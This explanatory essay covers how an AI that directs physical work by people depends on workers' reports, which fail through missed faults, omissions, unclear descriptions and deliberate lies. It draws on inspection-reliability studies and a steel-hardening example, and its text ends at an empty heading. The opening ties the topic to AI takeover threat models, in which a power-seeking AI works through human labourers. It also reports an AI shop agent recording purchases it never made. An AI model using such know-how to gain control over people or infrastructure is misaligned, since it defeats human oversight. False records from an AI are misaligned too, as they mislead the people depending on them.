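# Errors, omissions and deliberate misreporting by workers whose reports an AI cannot check

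## What does an AI rely on when people are its eyes and hands?

AI-directed human labour is physical work that people do on an AI system's step-by-step instructions. The AI plans and decides, and people carry, cut, look and listen. Because the AI has no body and often few instruments, most of what it knows about the work comes from workers' reports. A report here is anything a worker tells the AI about the state of a machine, a material or the work done, whether in words, numbers or a log entry. Good reasoning protects the AI only up to a point, since a valid inference from a false reading can still lead to a false conclusion.

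In a few small businesses, an AI already relies on people to observe and act for it. Andon Labs sets up real shops run by AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own. Its San Francisco shop opened under an agent named Luna, which had a credit card, a phone number, internet access and a view through security cameras, according to blooloop. Luna could not paint a wall or stop a thief, so it hired people. At the company's café in Stockholm, an agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which the staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that co-founder Lukas Petersson joked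 that "there's no API for a coffee maker". Without an API, an interface through which one program operates another, someone has to stand at the machine and tell the AI what it is doing.

This question comes up in debates about AI risk because an AI that sought power might have to work through people first. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough 2025 research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, says that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure. It forecasts a stage in which AIs direct human labour before robots replace manual workers. During that stage, the AI would depend on what its workers told it, and their mistakes and lies might slow it down or expose it.

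### The cycle of instruction and report

The arrangement is a loop, and each turn of it has the same steps.

1. The AI sends an instruction, for example to read the temperature on a furnace display.
2. A worker interprets the instruction and acts on it.
3. The worker observes the result.
4. The worker reports some of what he or she observed.
5. The AI combines the report with earlier ones, infers the state of the process, and sends the next instruction.

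OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes this loop being used to improve a method of molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria to be copied. In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the joining reaction. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies that grew, and uploaded the counts, and the best results went into the model's next prompt. This went on for five rounds and 44 reactions, and a separate single round tested changes to the step that puts DNA into the bacteria. The best combination yielded 79 times as many correct clones as the starting method. Conditions were close to ideal, since the reports came from trained scientists who wanted the experiment to succeed and knew what a colony looks like. A factory worker on a night shift may care less about the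 result and know less about what they are reporting.

The AI can also introduce errors into the record itself. Lichtenberg reports that when about 25 Fortune journalists gave an Andon Labs agent dozens of purchasing requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it had not. An AI that finds a false entry should therefore check its own notes before suspecting a worker of lying.

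### A plant with soft parts

Suppose an AI runs a small plant that makes hardened steel parts. Workers cut steel bar into parts, heat them in a furnace, quench them (cool them fast) in a tank of oil, and test their hardness. For some weeks, some of the parts have come out soft. The AI has to find out why, relying almost entirely on what the workers say.

Above a certain temperature, called A3, this kind of steel changes into a form called austenite. If the austenite then cools fast enough, it becomes martensite, which is hard. Any region that never became austenite, or that cooled too slowly afterwards, contains softer forms such as ferrite. The AI might begin with four possible causes of the softness.

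The first is a drifting temperature probe. Furnaces commonly use thermocouples, which degrade with use. Gear Solutions' *Troubleshooting inadequate properties in heat treated steel* (2025) says plants typically recalibrate them every quarter and gives the usual target as only 14 to 27°C above A3. A probe that reads 20°C too high can therefore use up most or all of that margin while the display shows the temperature the AI asked for. A worker who correctly copies the display into the log then gives the AI a false temperature.

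Slow transfer to the oil would also make parts softer, because hot parts lose heat in the air on their way to the tank, and thin parts lose it fastest. Thermal Processing's *Capturing the critical transfer step* reports a computer simulation of cylinders made of a common low-carbon steel. With no delay, a quarter-inch cylinder had a surface hardness of about 46 on the Rockwell C scale. After about 40 seconds in the air, it had a surface hardness of about 21. A one-inch cylinder gained a little surface hardness with delays of up to 50 seconds and began to lose it only after that. The simulation used a water quench, so the figures would not apply to a plant that quenches in oil, but they do show that a half-minute delay, which few workers would think worth reporting, can matter a great deal for one part and hardly at all for the part beside it.

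Daniel Herring writes in Fastener World that water in quench oil can cause fires, soft spots and uneven hardness, and that some manufacturers think as little as 0.1 per cent is enough to change the quench dramatically. Contaminated oil may crackle when it heats up. A laboratory can measure the water if the sample is representative. Water is heavier than oil, and Heat Treat Today's *Quenching Technical Content* warns that the tank needs proper stirring when someone draws a sample. A worker who dips a jar into the top of a still tank may, in good faith, send the laboratory clean oil from a contaminated tank.

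The last possible cause is the wrong steel, which Gear Solutions' *Troubleshooting inadequate properties in heat-treated steel* calls one of the most common problems in the trade. The supplier's certificate should state the alloy, but it is another report the AI cannot check. The column suggests heat treating the same part, from the same batch of steel, in a similar furnace with the same oil. If the part comes out hard there, the steel is probably right and the fault is in the first furnace or its quench system. A small plant without a second furnace can send the steel to an outside laboratory.

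There are other possible causes. Parts may be touching one another in the basket, or the agitators that stir the oil may have stopped. The complaint that the parts are soft may also be misleading. A part that has lost carbon from its surface tests soft there, though the metal beneath may be sound, so the test may reflect only the surface unless the tester grinds off a little metal first.

### Where the information is lost

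If a worker logs "oil normal" on a day when there is water in the tank, the AI can't tell from those two words how the error arose. The worker may have stood by the tank and missed the crackle of water in the oil, noticed something was off but had no words for it, heard the crackle and left it out, or made up the entry without going to the tank.

Workers who can follow instructions but lack the training to know which signs matter will often miss a fault. For example, Gear Solutions' *Troubleshooting deficient properties in heat-treated steel* advises checking that each agitator shaft is turning in the right direction. But the impeller, the bladed part that moves the oil, may have come off the shaft and fallen to the bottom of the tank. If the AI asks whether the agitator is turning, the worker will look at the shaft and truthfully say yes, and the AI's question is as much at fault as the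 answer. An expert would clamp an ammeter on the motor's cable and find that the motor is drawing too little current.

An omission is something the worker saw or did but left out of the report, whether or not on purpose. Suppose a basket jams for half a minute on its way to the oil, and the worker frees it but logs only that the load went in. The worker may have thought the jam trivial, or may have caused it. A fabrication is a reported reading, check or event that never took place. The AI may discover an omission if it happens to ask about the right thing, but a fabrication removes the reason for asking because the report already seems to contain the answer.

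A worker may notice something but be unable to describe it, and neither training nor goodwill removes this problem. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge, which is skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may be mistaken about how she does it. We recognise a friend at a glance, though any description we could give would fit many strangers.

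Polanyi's explanation is that when we recognise a face or perform a skill, we attend to the whole and rely on the details without attending to them, and we can report well only what we attend to. Thermal Processing notes that experienced operators can estimate a part's surface temperature from its colour as it leaves the furnace. Such an operator may be right that a load "looked cold" but unable to say what shade it was when the AI asks.

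Worse, the operator may add something false. Polanyi cites an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary in which people saw nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. The subjects learned to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, yet when questioned they named the wrong ones. The experiment did not test skilled work such as running a furnace. If the result carries over, a skilled worker's verdict may deserve more trust than the reasons he gives for it, and an AI that presses for reasons may get false ones that the worker sincerely believes.

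Polanyi thought that studies of a craftsman's movements could uncover some of the tacit knowledge in a skill, but that such studies were always incomplete. He also held that close attention to the parts of a skill disrupts the performance of the whole, so asking a worker for a running commentary could spoil the work it was meant to reveal. Tacit knowledge also affects the instructions that an AI gives. Polanyi argued that a teacher who counts on the pupil's "intelligent and dexterous effort" has not fully defined what the pupil is to do, and the same is true of an AI that tells someone to lower the basket smoothly.

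Writers on automation have mostly used the remark differently. The World Economic Forum's *These are the jobs robots can't do* (2019) follows the economist David Autor in using it to argue that machines will struggle to take over work that nobody can spell out. An AI that directs human workers avoids that difficulty because the people keep the skill and do the work, but it still lacks a full account of what they did.

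### Four kinds of worker

How a report goes wrong depends partly on what the worker wants. A cooperative worker tries to do the job and report it truthfully, and errs mainly by not noticing something or not finding the words for it. A careless worker doesn't mean to mislead anyone but wants to be finished, and so skips checks, leaves out small problems and sometimes makes up a number. A suspicious worker distrusts the AI's purpose or the people behind it, and may withhold information or give the AI a false reading to see whether it notices. A hostile worker wants the AI to fail and chooses each report for its effect, even telling the truth when that will mislead the AI.

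These are descriptions of conduct, and one person can move between them in a week. The current trials mostly cover the friendlier kinds. Andon Labs employs the two full-time workers at its San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay, so they have less to gain from pleasing the AI than a worker whose wages depend on the log. The Fortune journalists did try to trick their purchasing agent. One of them used another AI to forge a letter on hotel stationery saying a request was officially approved, and the agent refused the request. Lichtenberg reports that it also refused requests for firearms and edible insects, so it may have refused this one without recognising the forgery.

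### Why asking again works for slips and not for lies

Random error puts readings sometimes above the true value and sometimes below it, and the error in one reading is unrelated to the error in the next. Averaging reduces this error: if single readings have a standard deviation of s around the true value, the average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of s divided by the square root of n. For example, if an honest worker's hardness readings on one uniform part have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation falls to 1 point for the average of four readings and to half a point for the average of sixteen.

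In the first screen of the cloning experiment, the scientists measured each reaction once. OpenAI reports that when they retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects. This is expected when the best results are picked from 44 single measurements, because some are high by luck. The retest also used a wider range of dilutions, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody had lied about the first results, and repeating the measurements was the right way to correct them.

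Now suppose the true hardness is 40 and a worker has decided to report about 50, varying the numbers a little so they look real. The average will be about 50 whether the AI gets sixteen reports or sixteen hundred. The formula above assumes that errors are independent, but these all come from the same decision. More reports therefore shrink the calculated margin of error around the wrong number, making the AI more confident but no more accurate.

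More witnesses also help if their errors are independent. If each worker has a one in five chance of wrongly answering a yes-or-no question, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 10 per cent of the time and a majority of five about 6 per cent. If the five collude by agreeing on their answer beforehand, their reports are worth no more than one. Honest workers can also make the same error without colluding. Five people who read the same drifting furnace display will all report the same wrong temperature.

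That last error is an honest, steady bias, which largely cancels when the AI compares results from the same worker. In the cloning work, a laboratory robot produced roughly a tenth as many colonies as people did, and running it again would not have closed the gap. Yet when the researchers divided each result by a baseline from the same source, robot or human, the improved method came out 2.13 times better with the robot and 2.39 times better with people. Comparison may not remove a deliberate bias, because someone who knows that the AI will compare two numbers can falsify both.

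To catch a lie, the AI needs evidence about the same fact that the reporting worker neither produced nor could alter. An outside laboratory's analysis of the steel would qualify if someone other than the worker chose and sent the sample. Such a check also catches honest mistakes, but it costs more than asking the worker again, and a plant cannot afford one for every line in the log. Ideally, the AI would reserve these checks for invented entries, but it cannot tell from an entry like "oil normal" whether the worker made it up.

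## What do people fail to notice when they look at machines and materials?

A worker can walk to the quench tank, look at the oil, write "oil normal" in good faith and still be wrong. Researchers have measured the reliability of such checks for decades, mostly by studying professional inspectors, using two rates. The miss rate is the share of real faults that an observer fails to report, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the observer reports as faulty. An AI running a small plant would more often depend on non-experts, who probably make more errors than the published figures suggest.

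### How much trained inspectors miss

Error rates of 20 to 30 per cent are common in visual inspection, according to *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), which summarises a literature review for the US nuclear weapons plants. The review also found that inspectors miss faults more often than they raise false alarms. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) traces the 20 to 30 per cent figure to a 1975 work by Drury and Fox. It also reports that error rates can fall to one in a thousand, but mainly in very simple accept-or-reject tasks.

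In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), See had 82 inspectors from weapons plants examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85 per cent of the defective parts, but also 35 per cent of the good ones. See notes that this detection rate is not vastly better than the industry average of 80 per cent and came with an unusually high scrap rate.

For the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days on ten tasks, most of them on the same Boeing 737. In one task they searched test panels for cracks growing out from under rivet heads. Of 117 cracks, the best inspector reported 77 and the worst 22. One inspector found 69 cracks and made 2 false calls, while another found 73 and made 40. In another task, 24 of 98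 small fittings inside the fuselage had cracks, and the eleven inspectors who did the task found between 12 and 21 of them. Inspectors who did well on one of these tasks did not reliably do well on the other, so an AI that has seen a worker catch worn bearings can't assume that he will catch a bad weld.

The FAA warned against treating these results as a measure of danger. Many of the cracks were smaller than those manufacturers and airlines count on inspectors to find, and some of the false calls were requests for an instrument check.

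Inspection has two main steps. In the search, the inspector has to spot a possible sign of a fault, and in the decision, he or she has to judge whether it is one. The FAA's researchers reviewed videotapes of eleven inspectors on the rivet panels to find out which step had failed. The inspectors' searches located only 44 to 69 per cent of the signs. Once they had stopped at a cracked rivet, six of the eleven judged it correctly at least 93 per cent of the time. Most of the missed cracks were therefore missed in the search. One inspector, however, recognised fewer than half of the cracks he stopped at, although he found twelve of the thirteen most obvious flaws on the aircraft itself. The researchers thought that the cracks in the panels did not look as he expected.

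Instruments help, but someone still has to interpret the readings. Nuclear plants test welds with ultrasound, and examiners qualify by finding known flaws in blind tests. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) describes a case at the Duane Arnold plant, where examiners found signs of cracking in 2007. Reviewers went back to the earlier inspections and found that the signs had already been there in 1999 and 2005. Poor contact between the probe and the pipe may have weakened the signal, and the software's coarse images made cracks hard to tell from harmless echoes.

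### The observer's threshold

Signal detection theory separates two things that a count of errors runs together: how well an observer can tell faulty items from sound ones, and how readily the observer calls something faulty. Suppose that each part makes an impression of some strength, x, on the inspector. For sound parts, x varies around 0. For faulty parts, it varies around a higher value, d′ (read "d prime"). Both have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the two overlap, so a faulty part will sometimes look better than a sound one. The inspector has a threshold, c, and reports a fault whenever x is above it. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

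- share of faulty parts reported (the hit rate, H) = Φ(d′ − c)
- share of sound parts reported (the false-alarm rate, F) = Φ(−c)

Training or a better view can raise d′, which reduces both kinds of error. Moving the threshold reduces one kind only by increasing the other. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ = z(H) − z(F). For the inspectors in See's experiment, with H at 0.85 and F at 0.35, d′ is 1.036 + 0.385, or about 1.42.

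If the same inspectors raised their thresholds until they rejected only 5 per cent of good parts, with no change in their ability to tell good parts from bad, c would be 1.645 and the miss rate would rise from 15 to 59 per cent. This estimate is rough because the calculation treats 82 people as one and assumes that both distributions have the same spread. Embrey (1976) tested the theory on the inspection of photographs of nuclear particles and found that a version with unequal spreads fitted his data.

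An AI could unintentionally shift its workers' thresholds for reporting faults. If every report stops the furnace for half an hour and brings twenty questions, workers will learn to report only obvious faults. If the AI asks them to report anything odd, it will hear about more real faults but also have to check more false alarms. It also shouldn't rank workers by the number of faults they report, because the one at the top may just have the lowest threshold.

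### Rare faults and unexpected ones

Faults were common in these experiments. About a quarter of the fittings in the FAA's test had cracks, whereas a plant worker may check the oil on a hundred good days before there is water in it. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed a much larger share of the targets when targets were rare. People who hardly ever find anything tend to stop searching sooner. They may also need a clearer sign before they report a fault, which is reasonable because a faint sign is more likely to mean nothing when faults are rare. The miss rate for a fault that turns up twice a year may therefore be well above the rate researchers measured.

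When faults are rare, people are also unsure what one looks like. The first six inspectors in the FAA's rivet task began with a large panel that had few cracks. They worked very slowly, and the researchers concluded that they were wondering what to look for. They tended to speed up after seeing their first large crack on the smaller panels, and the researchers changed the panel order for the other six inspectors.

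Colin Drury writes in the paper by See and colleagues that looking for defects becomes ineffective when they are as rare as one in a million, and that manufacturers watch for precursors such as a shift in the average of a process. An AI managing steel hardening could likewise ask for the hardness of a few parts from every load and track the average, which may drift before anyone finds a part that is plainly soft.

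People can also look straight at something and fail to notice it because they are searching for something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked radiologists to search the scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Most radiologists did not notice the gorilla, though eye-tracking showed that many of them had looked directly at it.

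The FAA saw the same thing happen with aircraft inspectors. One inspector used a magnifying glass to look for a crack at a spot where he knew from experience to expect one, and missed a clearly visible crack, an inch and a half long, three inches above. All twelve inspectors reported a crack that had cut a frame in two elsewhere on the aircraft, but only three reported another clearly visible crack about five inches away. At least one had moved on deliberately, saying that the whole frame would need splicing anyway. When a worker reports one large fault, the AI should ask whether he kept looking after he found it.

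A narrow question from the AI can have the same effect as the inspector's expectation. A worker told to listen for crackling oil may not notice that the parts in the basket are touching. But expectation also helps people find things. Nine inspectors found the same pair of cracks on the 737, and most described the area as a chronic trouble spot. The FAA judged that knowing a model's usual problems did more good than harm.

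### How much worse are novices?

Experience helps less than one might expect. In a side experiment, the FAA had 24 aircraft maintenance workers search the rivet panels. The twelve qualified inspectors found 50 per cent of the cracks, with a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent. The twelve mechanics and other maintenance staff found 45 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. These averages give a d′ of about 1.55 for the inspectors and 1.52 for the others. Most of the inspectors' lead may therefore have come from being readier to report a crack, but the difference in false-alarm rates was not statistically significant.

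Hrymak and Codd (2021), in *Improving Visual Inspection Reliability in Aircraft Maintenance*, tested 100 aircraft technicians on small aircraft that each had about 35 known defects, such as missing rivets, loose panels and oil caps left off. The researchers had planted some of the defects. Among those who inspected in their usual way, full-time technicians, who averaged 19 years' experience, found 39 per cent of the defects and apprentices found 32 per cent. In both groups of full-timers, the more experienced technicians tended to find fewer defects, though the link was statistically significant in only one group. Hrymak and Codd suspect that the experienced technicians looked where they had learned to expect faults and neglected the rest of the aircraft.

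In an experiment with 18 expert and novice inspectors of spectacle lenses, expertise affected both errors and speed (*Quality control in the optical industry*, 2009). In *Evaluation of expert skills in refinery patrol inspection*, experts in a simulated refinery found more defects than novices, but still only about 19 to 41 per cent of the defects. They had two minutes and could use only their eyes, whereas inspectors in a real refinery can also listen, smell and touch.

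Neither of the two aircraft experiments tested complete novices. Even the less expert groups were apprentices who had carried out pre-flight inspections before and mechanics who worked on aircraft every day, so we can only guess how much a novice would miss. A miss rate of 60 per cent is plausible, since the apprentices missed about two thirds of the defects and their experienced colleagues missed 61 per cent.

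An AI also can't easily tell in advance who will notice the most. Ann Speed, another contributor to the paper by See and colleagues, studied more than 1,000 airport security officers. No test or group of tests that her team tried explained more than 4 per cent of the variation in how accurately the officers searched bags. An AI would have to learn who is reliable by checking their work.

### What "nothing looks wrong" is worth

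Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of water in the oil and sends a worker to look, and the worker has a miss rate of 25 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In 1,000 such checks, there would be water in the oil in 100, and the worker would miss it in 25 of them. The oil would be clean in the other 900, and the worker would correctly pass it in 855. So 25 of the 880 reports of "nothing looks wrong" would be mistaken, and such a report lowers the chance of water from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

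If the worker misses 60 per cent of faults, 60 of the 915 "nothing looks wrong" reports are mistaken, and the chance of water falls only to 6.6 per cent. In general, if p is the chance of a fault before the report, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance of a fault after "nothing looks wrong" is pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)). The same reasoning gives the chance of a fault after the worker reports one.

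| Observer | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a fault after "nothing looks wrong" | Chance of a fault after "something is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good inspector (assumed) | 25% | 5% | 2.8% | 63% |
| Untrained worker (assumed) | 60% | 5% | 6.6% | 47% |
| Inspectors in See's experiment | 15% | 35% | 2.5% | 21% |

The AI learns little when the untrained worker reports no fault, but an alarm from him raises the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to nearly one in two. Approval from the inspectors in See's experiment is the most reassuring in the table, but their alarms are the weakest evidence of a fault. To interpret either kind of report, the AI needs a rough idea of how often that worker misses that kind of fault and how often he reports one that isn't there.

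If three untrained workers missed things independently and each reported nothing wrong, the chance of water would fall to 2.7 per cent, slightly lower than after one good inspector's report. But some faults are hard for everyone to find. Of the 64 flaws that the FAA listed on the aircraft, thirteen were each found by only one of the twelve inspectors, while at least nine inspectors found each of the easier ones. The list consists almost entirely of flaws that at least one inspector reported, so it leaves out any that all twelve missed. If the water makes no sound and leaves no visible trace, the third worker's report adds almost nothing to the first.

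In her experiment, See found that asking each worker how sure he was and sending a second person only to the doubtful items was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve accuracy. One likely reason is that an inspector who never looked at the fault has no cause to feel unsure.

### What instructions can improve

An AI can tell a worker where to look. In *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance*, Wenner and Spencer (2003) gave 42 inspectors different versions of the instructions for inspecting six areas of a Boeing 737. Inspectors whose instructions named more specific things to check found a higher share of a selected set of cracks. The researchers thought specific instructions could also help inspectors find defects that the instructions didn't name.

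Instructions help only if they are clear and people read them. In the FAA's benchmark, seven of the twelve inspectors missed a partly hidden crack at the exact spot marked in the drawing on their job card. Some inspectors had glanced at the card once and put it aside. The drawings were also hard to match to the aircraft, and the FAA recommended photographs of each area as the inspector would see it. When a card set the limits of an area by naming two fuselage frames, some inspectors examined the frames themselves and others only the space between them. An AI that asks for a check "from the furnace to the tank" should say whether that includes the furnace door.

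The order of the search also matters, and it is easy to teach. Hrymak and Codd gave 52 of their technicians a 40-minute lesson in dividing the aircraft into sections and scanning each one from left to right, row by row. These technicians found 56 per cent of the defects, compared with 36 per cent for those who worked in their usual way. After two more rounds of practice with feedback, they found about 70 per cent, and the apprentices had slightly overtaken the full-timers. The researchers could not assign individuals to the two methods at random and assigned whole groups instead. The trained technicians also took 49 minutes, compared with 26 for the others, so the extra time may explain part of the gain. The later rounds had no comparison group, so some of that improvement may have come from familiarity with the exercise.

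The FAA's 24 maintenance workers searched the panels in dim and in bright surroundings, and the difference in their results was not statistically significant. Their torches gave them plenty of light at close range in both conditions. Drury also found no effect of lighting among nine experienced sheet-steel inspectors. Once the worker has a good torch, an AI would probably gain more by asking him to get close and wipe the surface first than by asking for more light. The inspector who found the fewest cracks on the 737 disliked bending and kept his distance. In Japanese airline data that the FAA cites, the cracks inspectors found on dirty surfaces were longer than those they found on clean ones.

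Instructions do little for the decision step, where the worker has to recognise a sign. "Listen for crackling" doesn't help someone who can't tell the crackle of water from the ordinary noise of hot oil. Giving the worker something to compare with can partly solve this. Modern Casting's *Better Than Hit or Miss* explains that people are much better at judging whether two things match than whether one thing is acceptable on its own, and that casting inspectors do better with sample plates showing known categories of flaw. An AI could send a worker to the tank with a recording of contaminated oil heating up for comparison.

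Learning to notice faults takes practice with feedback from someone who knows the right answer. Hrymak and Codd could tell their technicians which areas they had searched badly because they had a list of the defects on each aircraft. An AI that depends on the workers themselves to find faults has no such list unless it arranges some faults itself. It could have a trusted worker slip a few parts of known softness into a batch, then count how many the worker testing hardness reports. Detection of water in the oil would be hard to test safely this way, because the water can start a fire.

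## What is lost when a non-expert describes what they see?

If a worker hears water crackling in the quench oil, the AI learns of it only if he puts it into words. He may lack the words or leave the noise out as trivial. He may also decide for himself that the oil is fine and report only that, or say yes when the AI asks whether everything sounded normal. The log entry is still "oil normal", even though he noticed the crackling and isn't lying.

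### Observations and conclusions

An observation is a statement of what someone saw, heard, smelled or felt, such as "the oil crackled for a few seconds when the basket went in". An interpretation is what the person thinks it meant, such as "oil normal". The line between them is not sharp, since even choosing "crackled" over "hissed" or "popped" takes some interpretation. As a rough test, a statement is an observation if a bystander who knew nothing about heat treatment could have confirmed it.

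An interpretation loses information because many different observations can lead to the same interpretation. Suppose a worker with perfect hearing checks a tank 1,000 times, and each time there is a 10 per cent chance that it contains water. The following invented numbers show what he might hear.

| Noise from the oil | Checks with water | Checks without water | Chance of water |
|---|---|---|---|
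| None | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| Faint crackle | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Loud crackle | 30 | 0 | 100% |

If the worker describes the noise, the AI can leave a quiet tank alone and send a sample to the laboratory after a faint crackle. If he instead writes "oil normal" unless the crackle is loud, he will write it 970 times, and the tank will contain water on 70 of those occasions (7.2 per cent). The AI then can't distinguish the 85 faint crackles, when the chance of water was nearly even, from the 885 quiet checks, when the oil was probably clean.

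The worker has applied his own threshold and reported only the result. If he described the noise, the AI could set the threshold itself, based on how bad a fire or a wasted laboratory test would be.

An experienced operator's verdict on a tank may be more reliable than his description of what he heard, because he may know more than he can put into words. The AI should ask for his verdict first and then ask what he heard. The same verdict from a new worker is worth much less, because he has few normal tanks to compare this one with.

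### Finding words for a sound

Ambulance call-takers face much the same problem as the AI, since they must work out what is happening from the description of an untrained person at the scene. Agonal breathing, the ineffective gasping that is common in the minutes after someone's heart stops, often misleads callers.

Perera, Riou and colleagues (*How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, 2025) listened to 375 calls to Western Australia's ambulance service about unconscious patients whom the call-takers had treated as cardiac arrests. They needed 23 categories to sort what callers said. Callers described patients as snoring, gurgling, panting, "barely" breathing or making funny noises, and the category of laboured breathing alone included "heavy", "struggling" and "fighting for air".

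The call-takers' script includes a yes-or-no question about whether the patient is breathing. In 32 of the calls, the caller said yes at some point, but 22 of those patients were in cardiac arrest. In 15 of the 32, the caller also said at another point that the patient was not breathing. A caller who says "He's breathing" of a gasping patient has already interpreted the gasps, even though the answer sounds like an observation. A yes lowered the chance of arrest only from 85 per cent, the rate across the whole sample, to 69 per cent.

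These calls do not show how often a yes is wrong in general. The call-takers had already judged every one of them to be an arrest, probably because the caller had said something else that contradicted the yes, and the sample leaves out any arrests they missed. A review, *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, lists unclear or misread breathing as a frequent reason for missing an arrest and reports that dispatchers trust the caller's description until it proves wrong. An older paper, *A survey of factors associated with the successful recognition of agonal breathing*, reports that call-takers recognised from 47 to 90 per cent of arrests in earlier studies.

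Under the Australian script, call-takers should treat an unconscious patient as being in cardiac arrest if the caller is unsure about the breathing. Callers were unsure in 56 of the calls that Perera and colleagues studied, and 43 of those patients were in arrest. An AI could likewise treat "not sure" about the oil as a reason to test it, whereas a busy manager might take that answer to mean there was nothing to report.

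The AI may also misunderstand ordinary words. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three large language models misspelled messages from invented patients. When a 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to drink and sleep, one model interpreted this as drinking water and recommended small sips. A worker who writes that the oil "spat a bit" could mean a noise or drops of hot oil on the floor. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that twelve fairly small open models were less accurate when the same medical cases were written in a patient's voice. Larger models may do better, but the AI should still ask what a worker means by a word before relying on it.

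### Facts that seem irrelevant

People report what they think matters, and a non-expert often doesn't know what does. Suppose a worker hosed down the floor beside the quench tank this morning. If the AI asks him about soft parts, he will probably talk about the furnace and not mention the water.

Hua and colleagues built a medical case in which the patient's first message mentions vomiting and suggests food poisoning. The message leaves out the deciding fact that the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which means the vomiting may be a sign of a dangerous complication. In one version of the test, another language model played the patient and answered only what the tested model asked. The diabetes came up in only one of six runs, two for each of the three models, before a scripted message revealed the missed injection. In another case, about a sore calf that might have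 been a blood clot, the long car ride that raised the suspicion came up in all six runs. Once the models had the deciding facts, they all recognised the danger. With so few runs and an AI playing the patient, these counts only illustrate the problem.

The patient's explanation seems to have influenced the models. When the first message mentioned vomiting and food poisoning, all three gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. When it was "chest hurt", all three began with warning signs of an emergency and asked questions. Hua and colleagues also cite a test of ChatGPT Health in which family or friends played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, this shifted the advice, mostly towards less urgent care. A plant worker who begins a report with "furnace running cold again" could similarly lead the AI to spend an hour on the furnace and never ask about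 the oil.

A finished account of a case is easier to reason from because whoever wrote it knew which facts mattered. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that four models diagnosed the same emergency patients much more accurately from the kind of text that benchmarks use than from what hospital staff knew when the patients arrived. Rewriting the arrival information as a narrative did not close the gap, which suggests that the missing facts mattered more than the style.

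### Guiding a repair from another room

In the first experiment in *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks* (Kraut, Fussell and Siegel, 2003), 60 students attempted three bicycle repairs, either alone with a manual or with an expert talking to them through a headset. The expert's help cut the average time from 16.5 minutes to 7.5 and raised the quality of the work from 51 to 79 per cent of the available points. Students did equally well whether the expert had a view from a camera on the student's head or only the student's voice.

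Having the helper in the room was better still. In a second experiment, 25 workers each did one repair with a helper beside them, one with a helper on an audio link, and one with a helper who also had the camera view. Repairs took about 9 minutes on average with the helper present and about 13 with either remote link.

Some of the extra time went on naming things. Many workers did not know what a derailleur was (it moves the chain between gears). When the helper was alongside, a worker could point to a part and ask about it. Over the audio link, one helper described a part as the piece with the other half of the clamp on it, and the worker said he was confused.

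A remote helper also can't catch a mistake that the worker doesn't know he is making. In one of the side-by-side sessions, a worker said that a part still needed tightening and that tightening was the hardest bit. The helper, who was watching, pointed out that the worker was loosening it. Over an audio link, the helper would have heard only that the tightening was going slowly.

Workers without the camera gave more detail about what they were holding, what they had finished and whether they had understood. Helpers who could see the video offered more advice without being asked, but the view was narrow, and pairs spent part of their time working out what the helper could see. The equipment was crude by today's standards, and studies of other video systems have had mixed results. Still, an AI with a camera view should expect its workers to tell it less, and may need to keep asking about things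 the camera doesn't show.

### Questions that suggest their own answer

In one audio session that Kraut and colleagues recorded, the worker reported that the work was "not perfectly lined up". The helper asked whether it looked rideable, the worker agreed, and the helper said that was good. The worker had made a useful observation but, in answering the question, ended up approving the work. In another session, the helper told the worker to check the adjustment, adding "You know what it should look like", and the worker guessed that it looked okay.

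If the AI asks "Did the oil sound normal?", the worker can guess which answer it expects. A tired worker can say yes to end the conversation, and a new worker may say yes because he doesn't want to admit that he doesn't know what normal oil sounds like. The AI can avoid suggesting an answer by asking "What did you hear when the basket went in?"

Naming the possible signs can also influence what the worker thinks he sees. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of how patients use language models, one participant began to suspect a middle-ear infection after an AI listed the typical symptoms. But other participants said a model had taught them to describe their condition more precisely to a doctor, and specific instructions also help inspectors find faults. A reasonable compromise is for the AI to name the signs before the worker goes to look, start with an open question when he comes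 back, and ask about each sign only after he has given his own account.

### The Oxford trial and the laboratory trial

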